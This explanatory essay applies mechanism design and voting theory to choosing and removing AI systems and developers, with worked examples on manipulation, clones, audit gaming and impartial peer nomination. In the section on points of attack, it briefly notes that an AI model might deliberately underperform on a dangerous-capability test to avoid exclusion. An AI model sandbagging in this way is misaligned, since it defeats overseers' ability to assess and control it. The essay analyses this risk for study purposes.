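# Selecting and removing AI systems and developers when participants act strategically

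## What does it take to select or remove an AI system or its developer?

Selecting an AI system or its developer means choosing it over rivals, as when a hospital picks one of three diagnostic models. Removing one means forcing it out of a position it already holds, as when a company retires an old chatbot, a regulator revokes a licence or a developer goes bankrupt. Participants in these decisions usually have a stake in the result, and many act on it. For example, voters exaggerate their preferences, developers prepare for the test, and officials protect their own positions. Mechanism design, the branch of economics for which Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize, studies how to write rules for such participants.

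### The parts of a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report or do into an outcome, in this case which AI systems or developers are selected or removed. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) describes Hurwicz's version, in which participants send messages to a centre and a rule written beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Every mechanism for choosing or removing AI systems has candidates (the systems or developers at stake), selectors (anyone whose vote, score or report feeds the rule), information that reaches the selectors, a decision rule, and a consequence.

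Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, divided the consequence of an election into the outcome, which is the person who wins, and the payoff, which is how much each participant likes that result. When a developer wins a licence, the outcome is the same for two evaluators, but their payoffs may differ because only one of them gets a year of consulting work from it. Whoever writes the rules sets the outcomes directly but can change the payoffs only through the outcomes.

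The list of candidates can also rule out the option of building no system, as it does when a mechanism must pick one of three candidates. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of collective choice to AI development, and the first decision it lists is whether anyone should build a system for a given use at all. The paper also counts everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, so people can dispute who belongs on the list of selectors too.

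The mechanisms in use differ most in what they take as evidence:

- A vote runs on ballots, meaning what each voter claims to prefer.
- Peer judgement runs on the candidates' opinions of one another.
- A ranking runs on test scores or on users' comparisons of answers, as AI leaderboards do.
- An audit runs on tests, documents and inspections that the candidate usually knows are coming.
- A market runs on what customers buy and investors fund.
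- A government order runs on whatever the law lets an official rely on, and in June 2026 one such order forced two Anthropic models off the market.

### Four targets

A removal can target one version of a model, a product, a company, or the company's leaders. Removing one of these without the others is easier than one might expect.

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model (OpenAI, 2026). The name "GPT-4o" covered several versions. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retirements, chatgpt-4o-latest was to leave the API four days later and the oldest version, from May 2024, on October 23, while others stayed. According to the National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026), critics complained that the remaining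 version lacked the conversational depth of the one they had lost. For them the removal was complete, even though a version of GPT-4o was still on sale. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) likewise gives an earlier end date for the video generator's app, April 26, 2026, than for its API, September 24.

These retirements did not remove OpenAI itself. For nearly every model on its list of retired models, OpenAI recommends another OpenAI model as the replacement (Sora is an exception, with none). Retiring a version therefore tends to move customers to the same developer's next one. That is fine if the fault was in the version, but if it was in how the company trains or tests its models, the replacement may well have the same fault.

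Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, shows the opposite case, in which a company fails but its product carries on. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Its core team had already left for Google, as The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026) notes, and the service was to close only if no buyer wanted to run it. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models, subject to a court hearing on December 7 and 8. The former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had meanwhile become chief technology officer at Disney, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). The terms of sale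 exclude the accounts of users under 18, which arguably bears more directly on the harm alleged in the lawsuits than the bankruptcy does.

### How removal differs from selection

Formally, removal looks like the opposite of selection. For example, *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) gives two definitions of the problem of bribing voters that differ by a single word. In the constructive version, the briber wants a given candidate to win, and in the destructive version, the briber wants that candidate not to win.

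An incumbent can use its users, revenue and staff to resist removal. It also has more to lose than an applicant, because losing a licence means losing an existing business rather than the prospect of one. The people who benefit from the removal may each gain very little, perhaps a slightly lower risk of harm, so few of them will campaign for it.

The GPT-4o case suggests how much a small group of users can achieve. OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. By January 2026, OpenAI reported, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. A petition to keep it nonetheless drew more than 20,000 signatures, and some users wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, the National Herald reported. The campaign delayed the removal by about six months and, by OpenAI's account, had some influence on the personality of later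 models, but OpenAI still withdrew GPT-4o. This was an easy removal, since OpenAI was withdrawing its own product and nobody had to compel it. A developer fighting to keep its own licence could recruit customers like these and also pay for lawyers.

The campaign was still going in October. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described a new demand that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. If OpenAI had agreed, anyone with enough hardware could have run a copy, and any later decision to remove GPT-4o would have had little effect.

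Someone also has to enforce a removal, because a losing incumbent has to stop doing something profitable and may refuse, whereas a winning applicant will usually claim its licence unprompted. Hurwicz pointed out that the usual analysis of rules assumes that participants consider only legal moves and that some machinery produces the promised outcome. What he called the "true game" also includes illegal moves, which here would include serving customers after the licence has lapsed. In his terms, enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. That takes money, information and an authority willing to act.

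The prospect of removal also changes behaviour. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats the rule for whether an AI agent may continue as an incentive in itself. Such a rule can encourage the agent to behave well, or only to hide bad behaviour.

### Three developers, one licence

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, compete for a single licence to supply a public health service. Five evaluators score each of them from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Evaluators 4 and 5 earn part of their income from Cedar. Their honest opinions look like this:

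| Evaluator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 (income from Cedar) | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 (income from Cedar) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 32 | 22 |

If everyone reports honestly, Alder wins. But Evaluator 3 prefers Birch and cuts Alder's score from 5 to 0, which lowers Alder's total to 30 and lets Birch win with 32. Evaluator 3 is behaving strategically, which means acting or reporting to get a preferred outcome, whether or not the report is true. A mechanism is strategy-proof when no single participant can gain by misreporting, so adding up scores is not strategy-proof. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role can be manipulated this way.

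Evaluators 4 and 5 care more about their income than about merit, so they want Cedar to win, but neither can make that happen alone. If Evaluator 4 gives Cedar 10 and the others 0 while everyone else stays honest, Alder still wins with 28 points to Birch's 27 and Cedar's 26. If both do it, Cedar wins with 31, and Alder and Birch get 21 each. Two people who coordinate in this way form a coalition, and they may be able to manipulate a rule that no one could manipulate by lying alone.

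None of the other three evaluators could stop them alone. Evaluator 3 comes closest, but giving Alder 10 and Cedar 0 would still leave Alder with 26 and Cedar with 27. The situation is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can produce a bad result. Here, Cedar holds the licence even though all five evaluators, including the two on its payroll, privately rate Alder higher. Any two of the independent evaluators could change this result by both giving Alder 10 and Cedar 0, but then they too would be coordinating and misreporting.

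Now suppose the evaluators cannot tell how good each developer is. The licence is worth $9 million. Alder would spend $4 million on real safety testing before applying, while Birch and Cedar would skip the testing and spend $1 million each on their applications. If all three applied, each would have a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $3 million on average. Alder would expect to lose $1 million, so it does not apply. Birch and Cedar expect a profit, so they do. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a mechanism to attract or keep worse candidates because selectors cannot tell them from better ones.

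*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a provider pays an entry fee and the test evidence then determines how much it may charge for its service. The regulator sets the terms so that a provider that meets the requirement can expect to earn back the fee, and one that breaks it cannot. Providers that would break the requirement then choose not to enter, provided they calculate rationally and know their own quality.

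Even when no one lies or takes a bribe, a panel will make mistakes, because it sees only a sample of what a model does. Suppose that a year later the panel must decide whether to revoke the licence, and the limit is 2 percent harmful answers. It asks 100 questions and revokes the licence if three or more answers are harmful. If the model's true rate is 1 percent, well within the limit, it will still lose its licence about 8 percent of the time (a false removal). If its true rate is 4 percent, it will keep its licence about 23 percent of the time (a false retention).

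### Three points of attack

The selectors are the most obvious targets for pressure. *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) distinguishes manipulation, where voters misreport their preferences on their own initiative, from bribery, where an attacker pays them to change their ballots. Evaluators 4 and 5 don't fit neatly into either category, because Cedar never needs to ask them for anything as long as both know that their income comes from Cedar. The natural remedy is to exclude them, but in this example that leaves Alder and Birch tied at 21, so whoever breaks the tie decides who gets the licence.

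Candidates can also try to change the result through strategic candidacy, which means entering, withdrawing or duplicating a candidate. Suppose each evaluator names one favourite instead of giving scores. If Evaluators 4 and 5 back Cedar, Alder and Cedar have two votes each and Birch has one. Cedar then helps a fourth developer enter a clone, a near-copy of Alder's model. If Evaluator 2 prefers the copy, Alder drops to one vote and Cedar wins. This would fail under the original scoring rule, because a high score for the copy does not lower Alder's score.

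A candidate can also shape the evidence about itself. For example, a regulator may require that a model err at most 10 percent of the time in each of two patient groups. One of Cedar's models errs 14 percent of the time in the first group and 4 percent in the second, and another has the reverse figures, so both fail. But if Cedar sends each query to one of the two at random, the measured error is 9 percent in both groups, and the service passes. Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing results also counts as failing and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. Checklists of several separate tests often violate the first condition. Because the regulator sees only test results, banning such mixtures would also exclude an honest developer whose single model errs 9 percent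 of the time in each group.

The AI model itself could also game the selection process. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* points out that a poor test result may reflect deliberate underperformance rather than a limit on what the system can do. If the health service barred models above some level of dangerous capability, a model that recognised the test would have a reason to do badly on it.

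The body that runs the mechanism can also act strategically. Voting theorists use the word "control" for changes that the organiser makes to an election to get a result, such as adding or deleting voters or candidates. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) compares these with gerrymandering and with ballot-access rules that keep candidates off the ballot. The licensing body in the example could influence the result more subtly, by choosing the scoring rule after seeing the scores. Once Evaluators 4 and 5 have submitted their inflated scores, Cedar has the highest total, but Birch has the highest median (6, against 5 for Alder and 4 for Cedar). Both rules are defensible, so an official who may choose between them at that point can in effect choose the winner and use the scores to justify it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years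 of work, lists the organiser's limited ability to commit to its own rules among the field's main lines of development since 2006. Even the initial choice of rule may not be neutral. According to the Nobel Prize account of the theory, it can be expected to reflect the interests of whoever designs the institution.

A supervisor who watches the licensing body may need watching too. Hurwicz thought the chain of supervisors could end with elected officials, since voters can remove them, which gives them a selfish reason to keep the lower ranks honest. Supervisors can also watch one another in a circle, so that none goes unwatched. Either arrangement works only if the watching is effective, and voters who cannot tell a good licensing decision from a bad one have much the same problem as the evaluators who could not tell Alder from Cedar.

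## Can a vote choose well when voters and candidates act strategically?

A vote asks little of the people who take part, only an opinion about the candidates, so it is a natural rule for a panel that has to pick one AI model out of several. Suppose nine panellists must choose between models A, B and C, and honestly rank them like this:

| Panellists | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
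| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, where each voter names one model and the model with the most votes wins, A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two. Yet five of the nine voters think A is the worst. B would beat A by five to four and C by seven to two in head-to-head votes.

If C's two supporters both vote for B, their second choice, B wins by five to four. If only one of them does, A and B tie. C's developer can also make B win by withdrawing C before the vote, and would gain from doing so if it preferred B to A, perhaps because it owns a stake in B's developer. Either way, the panel selects the model that a majority prefers to each of the others, so strategic behaviour doesn't always make the outcome worse.

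The result now depends on what the voters expect of one another. If the panel believes that B has no chance, B's three supporters will vote for C, which then beats A by five to four, and none of them can gain by being the only one to switch back. Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, found such equilibria under plurality, in which voters assume that a candidate cannot win even though everyone may like that candidate.

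### Why changing the rule does not solve the problem

Two well-known rules do better with these nine ballots. Under both, voters rank all the models, and one model is removed at a time. Instant runoff removes the model with the fewest first places and passes each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot. C is removed first, its two ballots pass to B, and B beats A by five to four. Coombs' rule removes the model with the most last places. That is A, with five to C's four, and B then beats C by seven to two. Under either rule, no panellist or group of panellists could get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings in this example.

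However, changing one ballot can stop instant runoff from electing B. Suppose one of B's three supporters swaps B and C, so that C has three first places and B has two. B is eliminated first, its ballots pass to C, and C beats A by five to four, although B would still beat either rival head to head. A's four supporters like C least, so they have a reason not to rank A first. If two of them rank B first, A is eliminated instead and B beats C by six to three.

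Gibbard's result means that no design can remove this weakness altogether. The version for rankings, called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance. If such a rule accepts every possible ranking and at least three candidates can win, it is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning one particular voter's favourite always wins.

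The case of two voters, Ann and Ben, shows why. Ben's menu is the set of models he could get selected, given Ann's ballot.

1. If the rule is strategy-proof, Ben's honest ballot must get him the model he likes best on the menu. Otherwise he would submit whichever ballot does.
2. Now suppose Ann's favourite is A, and Ben's menu contains A and B but not C. Let Ann rank the models A, C, B and let Ben rank them C, B, A. Ben cannot have C, so B wins.
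3. If Ann had falsely put C first, both voters would have had C on top and C would have won. Ann prefers C to B, so she gains by lying, and the rule is not strategy-proof after all.
4. The menu must therefore contain either Ann's favourite alone, which makes Ann a dictator, or every model, which makes Ben one.

(The sketch skips some smaller steps: that a model both voters put first must win, that the menu depends only on Ann's favourite, and that it cannot be narrow for one favourite and full for another. Each follows from strategy-proofness in a similar way, and an induction extends the proof to more voters.)

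The argument fails with only two models because there is no third one to leave out. Simple majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, since voting for the option you like less can only help that option.

The theorem guarantees only that some set of ballots exists at which some voter could gain by lying, not that such ballots are common. To take advantage of them, the voter also has to guess roughly how everyone else will vote. A small expert panel whose members have worked together for years is probably more vulnerable to strategic voting than a large anonymous electorate, because its members can predict each other's votes more easily.

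### Candidates who enter or withdraw to change the result

In the changed example, where C wins under instant runoff, A's supporters wouldn't need to lie if A's developer withdrew A. All four of their ballots would then go to B, which would beat C by six to three. So instant runoff protects the panel against C's withdrawal in the original example but not against A's in this one.

In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) model elections in which potential candidates first decide whether to enter, and a voting procedure then picks a winner from those who did. They show that with three or more potential candidates, only a dictatorship meets two reasonable requirements. First, if all voters agree on the best entrant, that entrant must win. Second, a candidate who would lose when everyone enters must not be able to change the winner by dropping out.

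An earlier draft by Dutta and colleagues (1998) shows that the result holds even if every candidate prefers itself to all others, which is a realistic assumption for most developers. With a stronger version of the first requirement, it also holds when some candidates are voters, as when AI developers judge one another. The draft also examines a procedure in which candidates face one another in a fixed order, a majority eliminates the loser of each contest, and voters look ahead to later contests. Under this procedure, strategic entry enlarges the set of candidates who can win. In an example with three voters and four candidates, a candidate can win even though all three voters prefer the same rival.

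The choice of voting rule does help in the special case where someone enters a copy of an existing candidate. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with Tideman's own election as class treasurer at age 12. He was running against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any of them or level with one of them. They need not be copies in any technical sense. In the nine-voter example, B and C are clones because no voter ranks A between them, which is why B lost the plurality vote when C ran. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the group wins or, if none does, which outsider wins.

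Instant runoff passes this test, apart from some complications with ties. When a clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to another clone as long as one remains. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that it is the only rule to pass among those that score candidates by their positions on the ballots and repeatedly drop the lowest scorer. Tideman nonetheless thought instant runoff had serious shortcomings, because it can reject a candidate who would beat every rival head to head (as it did to B above), and because moving a candidate up on a ballot can make that candidate lose. He proposed ranked pairs instead, which builds a ranking from the head-to-head results, starting with the largest margin and skipping any result that contradicts those already used. For the nine original ballots, it ranks B first, C second and A third.

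Clones can also help the candidate they copy. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival below it on each ballot, and with the original ballots B wins with 12 points to A's 8 and C's 7. Suppose A's developer then enters two slightly worse copies of A, which every panellist ranks directly behind it. No panellist changes their ranking of A, B and C, but A now wins with 26 points to B's 22 and C's 17. A developer trying to win would therefore enter copies of its own model under Borda, but copies of a rival's model under plurality, so the scoring method matters a good deal on AI leaderboards, where a developer can submit many versions of a model.

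### Voting against a candidate

If the panel had to drop one of the three models and each panellist voted for the worst, A would be dropped, with five votes to C's four. The panel would therefore vote A both the best model and the worst, without any of the nine panellists changing their opinion.

Clones have the opposite effect in a plurality vote on removal, because similar candidates split the votes against them. Suppose five voters consider A the worst model and four consider C the worst. A's developer then adds a near-copy of A, and three of A's five opponents vote against the original while two vote against the copy. C now has the most votes against it and is removed. An unpopular developer could protect itself this way without winning over any of its critics.

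Coombs' rule has the same weakness. The version that Tideman uses eliminates models until one is left. It eliminates C first, then B, which A's four supporters now put last, leaving A and its copy. A version that stops as soon as some model has a majority of first places would elect B here.

Voting rules that count last places also encourage burying, which means ranking a strong rival below their honest position. Suppose B's three supporters ranked A second instead of C. Under Coombs' rule with honest voting, C is eliminated and B beats A by five to four. But if all four of A's supporters move B from second place to last, B has four last places to C's three and A's two. B is eliminated, B's ballots pass to A, and A wins by seven to two. Burying B would achieve nothing under instant runoff, because a ballot's lower places count only after its first choice has been eliminated.

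Burying can also backfire. With the original ballots, where B's supporters put C second, A is still eliminated first and C then beats B by six to three. A's supporters would have elected the model they like least because they misjudged other voters' second choices.

A more general version of this danger appears when each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins. Myerson found that this rule removes the plurality equilibria in which voters give up on a good candidate, but voters may have to take even a universally disliked candidate seriously. Suppose there is also a model D that all nine panellists consider the worst. If they all vote against D, the other three tie with no votes against them, so everyone is tempted to vote against a real rival instead. If A's and C's supporters then vote against B, and B's supporters vote against A, D ties with C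 for first place.

### Ways out and what they cost

Avoiding the theorem's conclusion means dropping one of its conditions, for example by restricting the rankings that panellists can have. In the original example, all nine rankings fit on a line with A at one end, B in the middle and C at the other, perhaps because A is the most permissive model and C the most cautious. Each panellist has a favourite point on the line and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median rule lists the nine favourites in order along the line (A four times, B three times, C twice) and picks the fifth, which is B. A's supporters cannot move the result towards A by lying, because their votes are already at that end, and the same is true of C's supporters at the other end.

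This is probably the best solution when the models differ mainly in one respect and everyone agrees on their order. If some panellists care most about caution, others about price and others about how well the model handles Welsh, there may be no order they all agree on.

Another way to remove the incentive to vote strategically is to use chance. The panel could draw one ballot at random and pick the model at the top of it, so nobody would have a reason to lie. But A, which a majority likes least, would win four times in nine, and B only three times in nine. Drawing two models at random and holding a majority vote between them is also strategy-proof, and works better here: B wins two times in three, C one time in three, and A never. However, one draw in three leaves B out, even if all nine panellists think B is the best. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategy-proof rule can use chance only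 in roughly these two ways, as *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains. If the rule must also never pick a candidate when everyone prefers another, the only option left is to draw one voter at random and pick that voter's favourite.

A voting rule can also aim for less than strategy-proofness, requiring only that every equilibrium has a tolerable result that no coalition can upset. Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, designed a mechanism that meets this requirement. Each voter has a number of vetoes, and the total across all voters is one fewer than the number of options. Everyone vetoes at the same time, and a lottery picks among the remaining options. In equilibrium, no two voters veto the same option, since that would waste a veto, so exactly one option remains and no lottery is needed.

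Suppose three delegates, one from each group of panellists, choose between A, B, C and the unpopular D, with one veto each. In one equilibrium the delegates veto D, C and A, and B wins. In another, A's delegate vetoes D, B's delegate vetoes A, C's delegate vetoes B, and C wins. Neither A nor D can win in any equilibrium. Kirneva and Núñez proved that if a voter has k vetoes, the result is never one of the k options that voter likes least. They also proved that no coalition can gain by a joint change of plan that its members would stick to. But the majority's choice can still lose, as in the second equilibrium, where C wins although two of the three delegates prefer B.

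The mechanism also assumes that voters know one another's preferences, which is plausible for a small committee but not for a public vote. It provides few vetoes when there are few options, so nine panellists choosing among three models would share two vetoes. A licensing body might also hesitate to commit itself to a lottery, even one that should never take place, but Kirneva and Núñez showed that when there are more options than voters, no mechanism without a lottery can achieve the same result.

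Decisions about removal often have only two options, keep or remove, and for those simple majority voting is already strategy-proof. It can still go wrong. Suppose three of five officials want to remove a model, but all five vote to keep it because each expects the others to. The vote is five to nothing, no official could change it alone, and so the mistake is an equilibrium. Kirneva and Nuñez, in *Designing binary social decisions*, note that requiring a supermajority does not cure this, and propose majority voting with random checks:

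1. Everyone votes, and the organiser publishes the votes.
2. The organiser puts the voters in a random order and asks them one by one whether they agree with the winning option, stopping at a bare majority of the voters (three out of five).
3. As soon as one of them agrees, the winning option stands.
4. If all of them disagree, the organiser draws one of the original votes at random and carries it out.

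An official who wants removal now has a reason to vote for it. If the three officials asked are the three who want removal, all will disagree with keeping the model, and the draw gives that one vote a one-in-five chance. Kirneva and Nuñez proved that the option most voters prefer wins in every equilibrium, and they extended the result to voters who are unsure of one another's preferences and to voters who may abstain.

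The incentive is very small, though. The three officials asked have a one-in-ten chance of being the right three, so changing one vote raises the chance of removal from zero to 2 percent. In a panel of nine with a majority of five, the same calculation gives about 0.09 percent. Any gain is enough for the proof, but an official who fears the developer or hopes to work for it may well want a larger one. Publishing the votes makes the problem worse, because the developer can see who voted against it.

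### Voting on how to build AI

Some AI training already resembles a vote. *Direct preference optimisation*, for example, trains a language model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. According to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, under ideal conditions this method favours answers in proportion to their Borda scores. The developer's choice of answers to compare can therefore affect which ones do well, much as extra copies of A did above. The chapter also warns that people may compare answers strategically if they expect to benefit.

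Bachmann and colleagues want to make such choices explicit and give the people affected a say in them, a programme they call collective control of AI. Votes could help settle which data a developer uses, how it resolves disagreements about labels, which type of model it trains and which principles the model follows. They match each choice with an existing kind of voting rule. To authorise a system for some use, for example, stakeholders would first vote to choose a few measures, such as accuracy and bias, and then set a minimum standard for each. For the type of model, they suggest a form of collective veto, so that the public could rule out unacceptable designs without having to pick the best one.

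The paper also proposes checking the finished system by treating it as a voting rule that takes in a user's request and all stakeholders' stated preferences and produces an answer. One can then count how often the answers violate standard requirements, such as that taking part should never leave a stakeholder worse off, or that the system should not give one answer when everyone prefers another.

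Bachmann and colleagues give manipulation little attention. The requirements they discuss do not include strategy-proofness, and they leave independence of clones to future work. They do recommend medians for setting numerical standards, partly to limit strategic voting, and theory supports that recommendation. Suppose five stakeholders want maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percent. If the last one asks for 50 percent instead, the average rises from 4.2 to 12.2 percent, but the median stays at 3 percent.

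A vote on which measures to use could be manipulated, since a developer's allies could vote for the ones on which its model does well. The paper calls choosing measures and standards together an open problem. A voter's preferred standard on one measure may also depend on the standard set for another. For example, someone might accept more missed diagnoses only if there are fewer false alarms. Taking a separate median for each standard would then no longer be safe from manipulation.

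The check on the finished system has a similar gap, because it relies on what stakeholders say they want. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps school pupils find university courses, and eight of the ten stakeholders are educational institutions that each want prominence for their own agenda. An institution that exaggerated its demands and got its way would appear to have been well served. Bachmann and colleagues leave the company that builds the chatbot out of the ten stakeholders who vote, because it ultimately decides how the system works. The company therefore also decides whether to act on the result.

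## What happens when the candidates judge one another?

Rival developers probably know more about an AI model's weaknesses than most officials or users do, so a body that has to choose among the developers may want to ask them. AI models also do some of this judging, since developers use them to rank other models and select training data. But these judges are also candidates, or are closely related to one, and giving an honest opinion may keep them from being chosen.

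Suppose six developers compete for a contract, and each must nominate one of the others:

| Developer | Nominates | Nominations received |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch | 3 |
| Birch | Alder | 2 |
| Cedar | Alder | 1 |
| Dogwood | Alder | 0 |
| Elm | Birch | 0 |
| Fir | Cedar | 0 |

If the contract goes to the candidate with the most nominations, Alder wins. But Birch can switch its nomination from Alder to Fir, which has no chance of winning. Alder and Birch then tie with two nominations each, which gives Birch an even chance of getting the contract.

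*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) collects evidence that people mark down their rivals when they stand to gain from it. In one workplace, employees marked down colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to mark up those who were not. In a laboratory art competition, participants gave direct competitors lower scores when the winners had to split the prize, but not when every winner received the same amount. In another experiment, participants addressed envelopes and then assessed one another's work. When a bonus depended on the assessments, they undercounted their rivals' envelopes and, to a greater extent, lowered their quality ratings, which are harder to check. A developer would probably also find it easier to give an unfairly low opinion of a rival's safety culture than to misreport a test score.

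### Impartial mechanisms

An organiser can audit the reports and punish false ones, or pay for truthful ones. Most of the theory instead studies rules that make each participant's report irrelevant to its own chances. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) calls a rule impartial if a participant's report never influences whether that participant wins. For a developer that cares only about winning, this is the same as strategy-proofness. Gibbard's theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem covers voters who may have any ranking of the candidates, and these voters care only about whether they themselves win.

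Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, proposed a simple impartial rule, the partition mechanism. With the six developers above, it works like this:

1. The organiser tosses a coin for each developer to put it on the left or the right. Say Alder, Dogwood and Elm land on the left, and Birch, Cedar and Fir on the right.
2. Another toss decides which side the winner will come from.
3. The organiser counts only nominations that come from the other side. If the winner must come from the left, Birch's and Cedar's nominations of Alder count, and Alder wins. If the winner must come from the right, Alder's and Elm's nominations of Birch count, and Birch wins.

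Birch can no longer gain by lying, because its nomination counts only when the winner comes from the left, and in that case Birch has already lost.

But the rule ignores nominations between developers on the same side. In this split, that excludes Dogwood's nomination of Alder and Fir's nomination of Cedar. Over all possible splits, with ties broken at random, Alder wins about 39 percent of the time, and a developer that nobody nominated wins about 17 percent of the time. The winner has 1.9 nominations on average, compared with Alder's three.

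Alon and colleagues proved that this average never falls below a quarter of the highest number of nominations. The most popular developer lands on the winning side half the time, and on average half of its supporters then land on the other side, where their nominations count. The worst case is a single nomination in the whole group, because the nominee is then sure of winning only if it lands on the winning side and its supporter lands on the other. With a suitable number of groups, the guarantee approaches 100 percent as the number of winners grows, so the rule works much better for drawing up a long shortlist than for picking one supplier.

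### How good can an impartial rule be?

In *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013), Fischer and Klimm doubled the guarantee to one half, which is the best possible if participants may abstain. To see why, suppose the only two developers nominate each other. At least one of them, say Alder, wins with a probability of one half or less. If Alder withdraws its nomination of Birch, impartiality means that Alder's chance of winning cannot change. Alder is then the only nominee, yet it still loses at least half the time. A rule that doesn't use randomness does worse, because one of the two developers is certain to lose, and it still loses after withdrawing its nomination and becoming the only nominee.

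The rule that reaches one half is the permutation mechanism. The organiser puts the developers in random order and considers them one by one, keeping a provisional winner. A new developer takes over if it has at least as many nominations from those earlier in the order, not counting the provisional winner's, as the provisional winner had from those before it. Suppose the order is Fir, Cedar, Birch, Alder, Dogwood, Elm. Cedar replaces Fir because neither has a nomination that counts yet, and Fir's nomination of Cedar then counts. Birch has no nomination from Fir, so it doesn't replace Cedar. Alder has one from Birch, which equals Cedar's one, so Alder takes over and remains the winner. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) explains that the rule is impartial because it considers a participant's votes only after that participant can no longer win.

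The guarantee of one half covers the worst cases, which involve very few nominations. If everyone must nominate exactly one rival, the permutation mechanism guarantees two thirds, according to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023). If the favourite has many nominations, the mechanism guarantees close to three quarters, and a more complicated rule guarantees close to 100 percent.

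Holzman and Moulin proved that, even when nominations are compulsory, no impartial rule can guarantee both that a developer wins if all its rivals nominate it and that a developer loses if nobody does. Four developers are enough to show the conflict. Suppose an impartial rule offers both guarantees, and the organiser shuffles the developers' names before applying it. The rule is now a lottery that treats all developers alike, and it is still impartial and still offers both guarantees.

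1. Alder nominates Birch, Birch nominates Cedar, Cedar nominates Dogwood, and Dogwood nominates Alder. All four are in the same position, so each has a one-in-four chance. If Alder switches to Cedar, Alder's chance must stay at one in four.
2. Now start again, with Alder and Cedar nominating each other, Birch nominating Cedar, and Dogwood nominating Alder. Only Alder and Cedar can win, and their positions are identical, so each has a one-in-two chance. If Cedar switches to Dogwood, Cedar's chance must stay at one in two. The nominations are now the same as at the end of step 1.
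3. With these nominations, Alder has one chance in four, Cedar one in two, and Birch none, because nobody nominates it. That leaves one in four for Dogwood.
4. If Dogwood switches from Alder to Cedar, all three rivals nominate Cedar, but Dogwood keeps its one-in-four chance. Cedar therefore loses a quarter of the time, although the rule was supposed to guarantee that it would win.

Olckers and Walsh describe one solution, which is to give the prize to a participant with more than half of all nominations and otherwise to nobody. This rule is impartial because only one developer can pass that mark, and its own nomination doesn't affect whether it does. But in the table above, Alder has exactly half the nominations, so nobody would get the contract. That may be acceptable for an award, but a hospital that needs a diagnostic model would have to find another way to choose one.

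Holzman and Moulin's own solution groups developers into districts of three or more, perhaps by type of product. A developer that wins a majority within its district becomes a finalist. Nominations from the developers who are not finalists then decide which finalist wins. The rule needs no lottery, but it needs a default winner in case no district produces a finalist, and that default could win without any nominations.

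Impartiality also conflicts with anonymous ballots. Holzman and Moulin showed that a rule that uses only the nomination totals and no randomness can be impartial only if it always chooses the same winner. The organiser has to know which nomination is Alder's to keep it from affecting whether Alder wins, so a small developer that depends on Alder must trust the organiser to keep its own nomination secret.

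Drawing one ballot at random, which is also strategy-proof in ordinary votes, avoids this difficulty because the ballots can be unsigned. Here, Alder wins half the time, Birch a third and Cedar a sixth, so the winner has 2.3 nominations on average, more than under the partition mechanism. But random drawing does badly in large groups with scattered opinions. If one of 100 developers has ten nominations and 90 others have one each, the winner has only 1.9 on average.

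### Letting candidates remove one another

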